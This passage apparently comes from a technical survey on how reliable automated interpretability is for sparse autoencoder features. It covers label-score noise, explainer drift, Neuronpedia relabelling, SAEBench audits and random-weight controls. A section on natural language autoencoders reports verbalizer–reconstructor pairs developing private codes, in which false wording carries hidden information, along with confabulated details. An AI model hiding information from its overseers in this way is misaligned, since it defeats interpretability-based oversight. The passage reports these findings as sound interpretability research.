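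The dictionaries sometimes scored differently despite the low figures for architecture. On Apertus, detection scores averaged 0.700 for BatchTopK and 0.618 for ReLU. Based on the paper's averages and standard deviations, that gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is medium to large by the usual convention. The paper's text, however, describes all the differences on Apertus as small.

Attributing the gap to the architecture would still be risky. In the explainer experiment, the same BatchTopK dictionary averaged only 0.617 with the same corpus, explainer and scorer. The two experiments sampled different features, but chance would rarely move an average over about 250 features that far. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the rule for which features qualified, must have changed the average as much as switching architectures did. This evidence is separate from the percentages, but it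 supports the paper's practical warning about comparing architectures by their label scores.

### Top features and similar labels

Researchers often score features to find a few good ones to study. When van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws, the overlap was close to chance. For detection on Apertus, the lift was 0.99, where 1 is the chance level. That experiment had 159 features, so two top tens shared fewer than one feature on average. The lift was also below 1 for simulation on both models.

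On Apertus, the detection lift across paraphrases was about 44, which means roughly nine of the top ten features were the same. Across explainers, the lift was about 6, with two features in common, even though the ICC was 0.846. One reason may be that detection scores are coarse. Each score is based on yes-or-no answers for 10 firing and 10 non-firing passages, so it can change only in steps of 0.05. Many features therefore tie, and a single changed answer can move one of them into or out of the top ten.

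Similar labels can still get different scores, so comparing labels can't replace scoring them again, though it would take less work. Van der Ben and colleagues turned each label into a vector and measured the cosine similarity between labels for the same feature. On Pythia, the average similarity was 0.892 across draws and 0.853 across explainers, yet the scores agreed less across draws than across explainers.

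In all five draws, the label for one Pythia feature described algebraic equations, and the average similarity between the labels was 0.964. The feature's detection score was 0.650 every time, but its simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177. The labels were too similar to explain such a large change in simulation scores, so van der Ben and colleagues attribute it to the passages used for scoring.

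The similarity figures are also hard to interpret without a baseline for unrelated labels. For one Apertus feature, the labels described headings on the Pile, passive sentences on Wikipedia and assembly code on GitHub, yet their average similarity was 0.814. Labels with a similarity of 0.85 may therefore have quite different meanings.

### Why new passages matter so much

The draw experiment tested the stability of the scores more strictly than the explainer experiment did. Both explainers saw the same examples, and the scorer tested their labels on the same passages. Each new draw gave the explainer new examples and apparently changed the test passages too. If a feature's test passages happen to be easy, both explainers' labels score higher, and the agreement between them looks like a stable property of the feature.

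A rough calculation suggests that this kind of luck has a large effect on scores. On Apertus, detection scores averaged about 0.60. A scorer could get this average by accepting 2 of the 10 firing passages and rejecting all 10 others. If its answers are independent, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.06, and other ways of averaging 0.60 give about the same or more. The actual standard deviation between features was only about 0.05, so nearly all of the apparent differences between features could come from which 20 passages were in the test.

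More passages would help. If one draw has an ICC of $r$, and the errors in different draws are independent, the average of $m$ draws has an ICC of

$$\text{ICC}_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues call good. The Apertus figure is very uncertain because the confidence interval for its ICC corresponds to a range of about 20 to more than 200 draws. Paulo and colleagues' tests use 200 passages per label, so they should already be much less noisy than tests with 20.

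Simulation may have had a similar problem. The paper describes predictions for each token, but the printed prompt contains an instruction to give one number per passage. If the researchers used that prompt, each score is a correlation over perhaps 10 or 20 points. Correlations between unrelated lists have a standard deviation of 0.33 for 10 points and 0.23 for 20. Within each draw, the scores of different features varied by a similar amount, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35.

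Random noise can't fully explain the differences between draws, however. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.522 in one draw and −0.124 in another. These scores are averages over more than 200 features, so luck with individual passages should mostly cancel out. The five draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus, from 0.459 down to −0.128, and purity showed similar agreement between the two models. Something about each draw must have affected nearly all features. For instance, if a draw's seed picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 passages, a draw with a wide spread of strengths would have been easier for all of them.

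These shared shifts lower the ICC for draws because they count as disagreement. But removing them would raise the simulation ICC only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, by a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. Such shifts don't affect the overlap between top tens, which was still near chance. Detection on Apertus had no such shift, with averages between 0.599 and 0.604, and its ICC was still only 0.071.

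In these tests, a new draw therefore does change scores more than a new explainer, but this reflects noise from small sets of test passages more than it reflects anything about explainers. Redrawing only the test passages, with each label fixed, would measure that noise directly. To see how much the label contributes, one could redraw only the explainer's examples and score the resulting labels on the same test passages.

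### How far the results apply

Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are both small, efficient models of similar ability. A much weaker or stronger explainer could change scores more, and Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers produce labels with higher scores. The prompt can also affect scores. When van der Ben and colleagues limited labels to ten words, simulation scores fell on Apertus but hardly changed on Pythia.

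They also kept the scorer fixed, so their results leave out one of the main sources of variation. In Puri and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 79% of the passages that GPT-4o had rated as clearly expressing a concept, while the smallest Llama model agreed on 21%. The fixed scorer, Gemini Flash, also wrote the paraphrases it scored, which could have made the scores look more stable. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC on Pythia fell from 0.650 to 0.459 for purity but rose slightly for detection.

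Differences between a feature's labels on different corpora are not always errors, because the feature may do something different in code than in an encyclopedia. One Pythia feature seems to do this. Its label was about bacteria and disease on the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, and about computer viruses on GitHub. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, and both labels fit a broader idea of infection. This explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, but van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement there too.

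Which features get a score also depends on the corpus. Of 258 Pythia features that fired on at least one corpus, 190 fired on all four. Only 121 fired on ten passages in each corpus, and features activated by rare text are the most likely to go unscored.

Finally, Van der Ben and colleagues varied each choice around a standard set-up without running every combination, and they call their variance estimates approximate. Their data can't show, for example, whether a better explainer would make scores less sensitive to the draw.

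Zhang and Wang found that the features responsible for the largest share of total activation were slightly harder to explain. Over all their dictionaries, scorers ranked passages correctly 61.8% of the time for these features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap persisted, on average, in a small test on six dictionaries that combined each of two explainers with each of two scorers. Findings based on averages over many features can therefore hold when the language model changes, even where the scores of single features are too noisy to rank them.

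## What happens to feature labels when the explainer is replaced

A new explainer can change a label's text as well as its score. Any such change is *explanation drift* if the feature has stayed the same. The new label may differ only in wording, or it may give readers a different idea of what the feature does.

In the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, switching from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o mini changed the labels' text almost as much as switching the corpus did. Over both subject models, the average similarity between labels was about 0.85 across explainers and 0.83 across corpora, compared with 0.95 for deliberate rewordings. Some of the difference is probably style, since GPT-4o mini tended to write longer labels. Similarity scores can't separate style from meaning, so a researcher has to look at what the labels predict.

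### Wording, scope and concept

Neuronpedia is a public database of features and their labels. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared its default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, with labels from an explainer they had trained. Some pairs of labels differed only in wording, and others differed in scope. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) shows a label changing to a different concept. A feature first labelled "citation numbers" was relabelled "say 8", meaning that it predicts an 8 as the next token.

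| Change | One label | Another label for the same feature |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Instances of the word 'have' in various forms and contexts" | "Instances of the verb 'have' in various forms" |
| Narrower concept | "Technical terms related to web development and design" | "HTML and CSS elements" |
| Different concept | "citation numbers" | "say 8" |

Some label changes are hard to classify. GPT-5 labelled one Llama feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", while He and colleagues' explainer labelled it as film titles containing "Hates". They treat GPT-5's label as a hallucination, but it may only be far too broad, since "hates" is such a verb. A sentence written from GPT-5's label did not activate the feature, while a sentence listing invented film titles such as *The Dog Hates Mondays* activated it strongly.

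### Testing two labels on the same text

To find out which kind of change has occurred, a researcher can give both labels to the same scorer, with the same prompt and the same held-out passages. The average score is not enough. Suppose the feature fires on 100 of the passages and not on another 100:

| Label | Firing passages accepted | Non-firing passages accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
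| Narrow | 60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Broad | 100 | 40 | 0.80 |

A feature's old and new labels can get the same score even when the scorer makes different errors with each. For example, it might miss 40 passages where the feature fires when using one label, and wrongly accept 40 where the feature doesn't fire when using the other. Comparing the scorer's answers passage by passage reveals the difference. If only the wording has changed, the scorer should give nearly the same answers for both labels. If the new label is broader, the scorer should accept almost everything it accepted under the old one, plus more. If the concept has changed, the scorer should accept many passages under each label that it rejects under the other.

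Scorers are noisy, so some answers will change even if the new label is equivalent to the old one. Scoring the old label twice, and then scoring a paraphrase of it, shows how much change to expect. A researcher can then count the passages where the old and new labels lead to different answers. If the new label leads to the right answer on 15 of 20 such passages, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

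The passages also have to distinguish between the labels, and random passages often don't. EleutherAI suggests finding difficult passages in text that activates features with similar decoder directions.

Simulation scores measured on different text can't show that two labels agree. One Apertus feature had a label describing headings, which scored 0.68 on the Pile, and another describing assembly code, which scored 0.82 on GitHub.

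Testing labels on the same natural text can still miss errors. Puri and colleagues describe a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that an explainer had labelled "belt". The label did well on natural passages, but passages that a language model wrote from it did not reliably activate the feature. A useful second test is therefore to write new passages from each label and run them through the subject model.

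### One GPT-2 feature with two labels

Feature 4486 in Neuronpedia's GPT-2 dictionary 0-res-jb has two labels:

- **GPT-3.5 Turbo:** "versions or revisions mentioned within a text"
- **GPT-4o mini:** "mentions of software versions or revisions"

Both explainers used the same method. The dictionary reads activations before GPT-2's first layer, where each activation contains only a token's identity and position. The feature's activation therefore can't depend on whether the word "Version" refers to software, a song or the Bible. This is evidence against the newer label, which appears to narrow the concept to software.

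Neuronpedia also lists the feature's top *logits*. A logit is the model's score for a possible next token, and the top logits are the tokens whose scores the feature's decoder direction raises most. Here they are all forms of "version", with the capitalised word first. None is specific to software, and none is a form of "revision", which appears in both labels.

The newer label could still score well if most web text containing "Version" is about software. A fair test would include passages about software versions, Bible versions, cover versions of songs and document revisions. If the feature fires on "King James Version", the label should not include the word "software". Random passages would be a poor choice because the feature fires on only 0.007% of tokens, so fewer than one in 100 passages of 128 tokens would contain a firing.

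### How Neuronpedia changed its labels

An older method for labeling features, based on OpenAI's 2023 work, gives the explainer the places where a feature fired and how strongly. This can miss features whose main role is to predict what comes next. In June 2025, Neuronpedia introduced a method that adds the top logits and a list of the tokens that immediately follow the strongest activations. The prompt also requests a short answer.

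Lin gives three examples from Gemma 2 2B. One label changed from a mixture of locations, political words and code to "cities", because all the top logits were cities. Another was shortened from 23 words to "sounds". The third example is the "say 8" feature, which even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labelled "citation numbers" under the old method. The logits did not reveal this feature's pattern, but the token after each of its strongest activations was an 8. Lin warns that the method may miss subtle patterns over longer passages, although Neuronpedia had not yet found a case.

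EleutherAI had run into the same problem in 2024. One feature fired on function words and punctuation that seemed to have nothing in common, but it most increased the logits of "her", "she" and similar words. A label such as "promotes female pronouns" may describe this feature's effect well and still fail a detection test, which checks only where the feature fires. In tests by Puri and colleagues, labels based only on a feature's output direction scored 0.29 for *faithfulness*, which measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model write about the labelled concept. Labels based on firing examples scored 0.21, but they described the feature's triggers much better.

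Later in 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced updated labels for many Gemma Scope features. The new labels came from a new "General Explainer" prompt, designed for models that reason before answering, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The update covered 26 dictionaries, with about 1.6 million features in total, for selected layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The announcement doesn't include scores or a side-by-side comparison of old and new labels, so readers can't tell from it how many labels changed in meaning.

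For Gemma 2 2B, the refresh covered only even-numbered layers from 16 to 24. Anyone who now compares labels in layers 16 and 17 may be comparing two labelling methods as well as two layers. This could affect a repeat of Balagansky and colleagues' study, which used labels to check whether features persist from layer to layer.

### Effects of the explainer and the prompt

Puri and colleagues tested six explainers on Gemma Scope features. Their *clarity* score measures whether text written from a label activates the feature. If $p$ is the probability that a passage written from the label activates the feature more strongly than an ordinary passage does, clarity is $|2p - 1|$. A clarity of 0.6 therefore usually means that the written passage has the higher activation about 80% of the time.

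| Explainer | Clarity | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The smallest model was clearly inadequate and often failed to follow the required answer format. Above 3 billion parameters, increasing model size brought modest gains. Changes to the prompt had effects of similar size. Adding 20 worked examples raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, about as much as replacing Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-4o. Showing the explainer 50 passages where the feature fires, instead of 5, raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60.

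The gap was larger between Puri and colleagues' labels, which scored 0.57 for clarity, and Neuronpedia's labels for the same dictionary, which scored 0.43. Puri and colleagues say the two methods differ mainly in prompts and data preparation. However, they had refined their prompts using their own evaluation framework, which gives their labels an advantage when the same framework scores them.

He and colleagues tested newer explainers by asking a language model to write text from each label and measuring how often the text triggered the feature. These are the percentages for the first of the two layers they tested in each subject model:

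| Subject model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |

GPT-5's labels did much better than GPT-4o mini's on two models and slightly worse on the third. The newer explainers improved less on a test of how well labels describe a feature's effect on the output, with changes ranging from a 2-point loss to a 7-point gain. All the labels except SAEExplainer's came from Neuronpedia, which has used several prompts, so the prompts may have differed as well as the explainers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, and newer general-purpose models could do better.

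### The risks of hosted explainers

Many explainers run only on their provider's servers. If the provider retires one, researchers can still read its labels but can't rerun it to check whether a surprising label was typical of its output. A team that later adds another dictionary will have to label it with a different explainer, which makes the new labels harder to compare with the old ones.

A provider can also update a model without changing its name. Neuronpedia attributes the older label for feature 4486 to "gpt-3.5-turbo", which doesn't identify a dated version. Puri and colleagues give the dated version of their evaluator, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the explainer's version, but when describing their explainer experiment they write only "Gemini Flash", which covers several generations of models.

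Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. The *temperature* setting controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero it always takes the highest-scoring one. This should give the same label every time, but computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

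Real rounding errors are much smaller, but they can vary with the number of other requests the server is processing, because that number can affect the order of addition. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the explainer picks. The rest of the label may then change too, because the explainer continues from a different word.

A team can estimate this variation by sending the same saved prompts several times on one day. If it repeats this months later and finds much larger differences, the provider has probably changed the model or the way it runs.

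If a team keeps a copy of an open-weight explainer's weights, a provider can't retire or silently update that copy, although rounding can still cause differences. In July 2024, EleutherAI found that open models wrote somewhat worse labels than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would have cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $8,500 with Claude.

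### Explainers trained for the job

Some researchers train an explainer that takes a feature's direction as input instead of a list of examples. SAEExplainer, by He and colleagues, is a language model that receives the feature's decoder direction added to its own activations. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes several candidate labels for each new feature, and another language model writes text from each candidate. The candidate whose text activates the feature most strongly becomes the preferred answer for further training, and a weaker one becomes the answer to avoid. The researchers run this process twice.

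The label can change at every stage:

| Stage | Label for a Llama feature (shortened) | Share of written texts that triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | naval ships and their specifications | 0.0 |
| First round | shipbuilding and naval history | 0.8 |
| Second round | shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy | 1.0 |

The final label scores best on this test, but the test favors narrow labels. The training score is the strongest activation that any of the written texts produces, so a label that names one powerful trigger can score higher than one that covers everything the feature responds to. The explainer also starts from GPT-4o mini's labels, so updating the labels on Neuronpedia would change the explainer's training data.

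Retraining the same explainer with a different seed could change the labels too. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which also trains models to put features into words, reports one run of each configuration, so its results can't show how much the labels would vary between runs.

*Natural language autoencoders* describe whole activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text. Neuronpedia (2026) now hosts such models. The verbalizer samples its text at temperature 1, so repeated descriptions of one activation can differ even without retraining.

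Nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be true. Before the joint training, both models learn from text summaries written by Claude, and the style of these summaries persists. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether their content matters as well. The researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary descriptions by Claude and another on descriptions that Claude had made deliberately false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the final explanations:

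| Starting descriptions | Activation variance explained | Plausible claims before joint training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one's descriptions contained about ten times as many plausible claims as the other's. Joint training removed useless text. When every starting description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. False claims may survive because they still help the reconstructor, or because the reconstructor depends mostly on the part about the last token, which even the false descriptions usually quoted correctly. An autoencoder trained on that part alone explained 67% of the variance.

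This was a small experiment on an older model. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of those about details judged plausible. Yet it explained only 61% of the variance, so better reconstruction does not imply more accurate text.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that verbalizers and reconstructors trained together developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that the reconstructor needed. This happened in an artificial setting where the correct descriptions were known. A separately trained pair could develop a different code. One way to test this would be to give text from one pair's verbalizer to another pair's reconstructor.

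Explanations also depend on how long the explainer is trained. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour as training continued, but also included more unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method kept the gains and limited the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on all their tests, which included catching a model's silent fabrications, improved early in training, but that longer training could make some results worse.

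### Evaluating features without labels

Researchers may not need a label to find out whether a feature is interpretable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used *intruder detection*, in which a judge sees four passages on which a feature fired and one on which it didn't, and tries to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 features from the small language model SmolLM2, people were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% for the strongest activations.

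Even without an explainer, testing thousands of features requires a language model as the judge. Replacing one large judge with another had little effect on which features scored well. Scores from Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ 32B correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another and at 0.77 to 0.84 with human scores. Scores from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B matched the others less closely. The human scores are rough because Paulo and Belrose did the judging themselves and saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features.

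Intruder detection can help to explain a bad label score, though it can't show what a feature means. If judges easily find the intruder but the label still scores badly, the feature probably has a recognisable pattern that the explainer missed or described poorly.

Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the judge with a small embedding model, which turns passages into vectors and checks whether those on which the feature fires are close together. A team could store such a model and run it cheaply for years. But its scores were near chance except for the strongest activations, and their correlation with human scores was only 0.48. The model probably gave too little weight to the token on which the feature fired.

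## How far benchmark scores can be trusted

Researchers who propose a new kind of sparse autoencoder usually support it with average scores over many features. The standard source of those scores is SAEBench, a suite of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in 2025. Chanin, a SAEBench co-author, later checked the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) by rerunning them on unchanged dictionaries, tracking scores during training, and comparing some scores with the known truth on artificial data.

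### What SAEBench measures

The audit covers six tests of overall quality:

- **Sparse probing:** find the $k$ features that differ most between texts with some property, such as being in French, and texts without it. Then train a simple classifier on those features and report its accuracy. The standard version uses 5 datasets.
- **Sae-probes:** the same idea with 113 datasets and more careful tuning of the classifier.
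- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** train a classifier to recognise a profession from biased data, for instance data in which all the doctors are men. Then remove the $N$ features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** train a classifier for each of four professions and remove the $N$ features that matter most to one of them. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the average damage to the other three.
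- **Automated interpretability:** label 1,000 randomly chosen features and average the labels' detection scores.
- **RAVEL:** use features to change one fact that the subject model reports, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The *cause* score measures the intended change, the *isolation* score measures how well the other facts survive, and the *disentanglement* score is the average of the two.

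### The smallest difference that means anything

Chanin ran each test five times with different seeds on the same Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features, so any variation came from the tests.

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
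| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies to someone who runs a test once on each of two dictionaries. If a single score has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between two scores has variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma$ known, chance alone would produce a difference above $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$, 5% of the time. But five runs give only a rough estimate, $s$, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

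$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

For automated interpretability, the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.004, or about 0.016, so a dictionary that scores 0.85 is not reliably better than one that scores 0.84. TPP at its usual setting of $N=10$ has a mean of 0.025 and a minimum reliable difference of about 0.04, so even a score twice the mean could be noise.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about $2.3s$ for three runs per dictionary and $1.5s$ for five, although the paper lists 1.6 and 1.0. The noise varied by up to a factor of two among the four dictionaries Chanin tested, so the table is only a guide for others.

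The RAVEL disentanglement score, the average of the cause and isolation scores, varied less between runs than it would if those two scores were independent. Isolation had a standard deviation of 0.018, and that of cause was similar. If they were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it was 0.001. Runs that changed the intended fact more must therefore also have disturbed the other facts more.

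### Steady averages of unsteady scores

Chanin measured a standard deviation of 0.004 for automated interpretability, while van der Ben and colleagues found near-zero reliability for single features when they drew new passages. Both results can be right, because independent errors largely cancel in an average. If each feature's score has an error of 0.15, the error of the mean is about 0.01 over 250 features ($0.15/\sqrt{250}$) and about 0.005 over 1,000, which is close to Chanin's figure.

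Averaging over many features reduces the error in comparisons between dictionaries, but not in rankings of individual features. Suppose two features have true scores of 0.80 and 0.85, each measured with an error of 0.15. Measuring each once will put them in the wrong order about 41% of the time. If two dictionaries differ by the same 0.05 in their averages over 250 features, they should be ranked in the wrong order about once in 10,000 comparisons.

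The audit also gives a rough idea of how much a single feature's score varies when the test is repeated. In a second version of the test, Chanin used the same 1,000 features every time, which removes variation from the choice of features. The average score then had a standard deviation of 0.002 or 0.003, depending on the dictionary. If the errors are independent, multiplying by $\sqrt{1000}$ gives a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.09 for a single feature. A benchmark with a threshold of 0.016 can therefore be good enough for comparing two dictionaries but poor for choosing which features to study.

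Averaging over many features does not remove an error that shifts all their scores in the same direction. A lenient scorer would raise every label's score, and including more features would only make the inflated average look more precise.

### Telling similar dictionaries apart

The minimum reliable difference accounts for noise in the test, but retraining a dictionary also changes its score. To measure both effects, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, which is the kind of small design choice that researchers want to use benchmarks to decide.

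For each of 34 metrics, Chanin compared the variation between variants with the variation between seeds and between checkpoints of the same run. In simulations of pure noise, the variants accounted for more than 20% of the total less than once in 1,000 trials. Only 7 of the 34 metrics passed that mark:

- mean squared reconstruction error
- explained variance
- cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions
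- the share of features that are alive
- sae-probes with $k=1$
- sae-probes with $k=5$
- RAVEL disentanglement

The first three all measure reconstruction, so the list contains fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence. Automated interpretability reached 16%, which Chanin considers weak evidence.

The simulation also treats the nine checkpoints from one training run as independent, although they are the same dictionary at different stages of training. If each run counts only once, the case for RAVEL is much weaker, because by a rough calculation from the published shares, seed noise alone would produce differences as large as RAVEL's about one time in ten. The two sae-probes scores still pass comfortably.

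On nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at $N=10$, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. If winners were chosen at random, all three would differ 38% of the time, so this is weak evidence about any one metric. But it does show that a team that trains each variant once and publishes the winner could have published a different one with another seed.

Different metrics also ranked these variants differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08 between metrics, compared with 0.44 for four dictionaries that Chanin designed to be very different. A new architecture's large advantage should show up on several tests, but SAEBench can't show which option is better for most small design choices.

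### Why Chanin would drop two tests

The four very different dictionaries were two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka dictionaries, each with 50 or 100 active features. Chanin trained them on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training. Most scores rose with training, but TPP fell for all four dictionaries when $N$ was 50 or more, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries even at $N=10$. In one case the trend was a fall of about 0.09 over the run, roughly three times the minimum reliable difference in the table.

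A score that falls with more training doesn't prove that the test is wrong, because the training could improve reconstruction while making concepts harder to isolate. The artificial data give better evidence of whether a test is wrong because their true features are known.

Chanin trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 features on activations built from 16,384 known features. A good test should give higher scores to dictionaries whose directions are closer to the true ones. Sparse probing did this fairly well. With $k=16$, the rank correlation between its scores and the dictionaries' similarity to the true features was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of them. For TPP at $N=10$, the correlation was −0.03.

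SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65 with dictionary quality at $N=10$ but −0.64 at $N=500$, so better dictionaries tended to score worse at $N=500$. Even at $N=10$, a perfect dictionary made of 4,096 true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. When Chanin made the true features fire 1.5 times as often, the correlation at $N=10$ fell to −0.10, though this figure comes from only five dictionaries.

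Chanin recommends avoiding both tests, and the evidence supports that. Sparse probing also has a weakness. It barely distinguished better dictionaries from worse ones, because nearly every trained dictionary could detect single features with over 99% accuracy, while similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretability and RAVEL have not been checked this way, because they need natural language and a real model.

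Dropping SCR and TPP has a drawback, as another of Chanin's experiments shows. Chanin damaged a Gemma Scope dictionary in two ways. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the features. The other had random weights, with a threshold that kept the usual number of features active.

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
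| Sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three tests use only the encoder, so they can't detect a decoder that is completely wrong. Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL is the only one of the six that can, though reconstruction error would also reveal the fault.

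The last column shows that scores that repeat well can still mislead. Guessing would give 0.5 on sparse probing, and random weights get 0.744, about two thirds of the way from 0.5 to the original score. Someone who saw only the 0.744 might think it came from a weak but meaningful dictionary.

### Features of a model that has learned nothing

Researchers can also randomize the subject model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. A random copy has learned nothing, so features found in it cannot reveal a learned computation.

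Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether the marked words in a passage fit the label. In the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained model, but the gap was wider in the small models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which the model received a new random vector for every occurrence of a word. Scores in this control fell almost to chance, so the procedure does not give high scores to everything.

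The control suggests where the high scores come from. A random network still receives the same vector each time it reads the same word, so a dictionary can learn a feature that fires on that word alone. Such a feature is very easy to label. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation. $H$ is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and $\ln m$ for one that fires equally on $m$ tokens. $H$ rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random copies. The two kinds of model have different features, but the average label score does not reflect the difference.

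Bricken and colleagues had already used this kind of control in 2023, when they trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights. The dictionary contained many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature", and they could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the mix of words in the data alone would.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders made similar points when the new results came out. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter accepted the results but attributed the similar scores to single-token features. Another blamed the evaluation method and predicted that features from random networks would look "qualitatively much worse" on inspection.

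This reply defends the dictionaries but not the scores, and Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that a high average label score can't show that a dictionary has learned something from a trained model, not that dictionaries learn nothing from trained models. Agreement between seeds may be a better guide, since it was very low for the randomised GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues studied.

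### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained subject model and randomises part of the dictionary instead. Besides freezing the encoder or the decoder, the researchers tested a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

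| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
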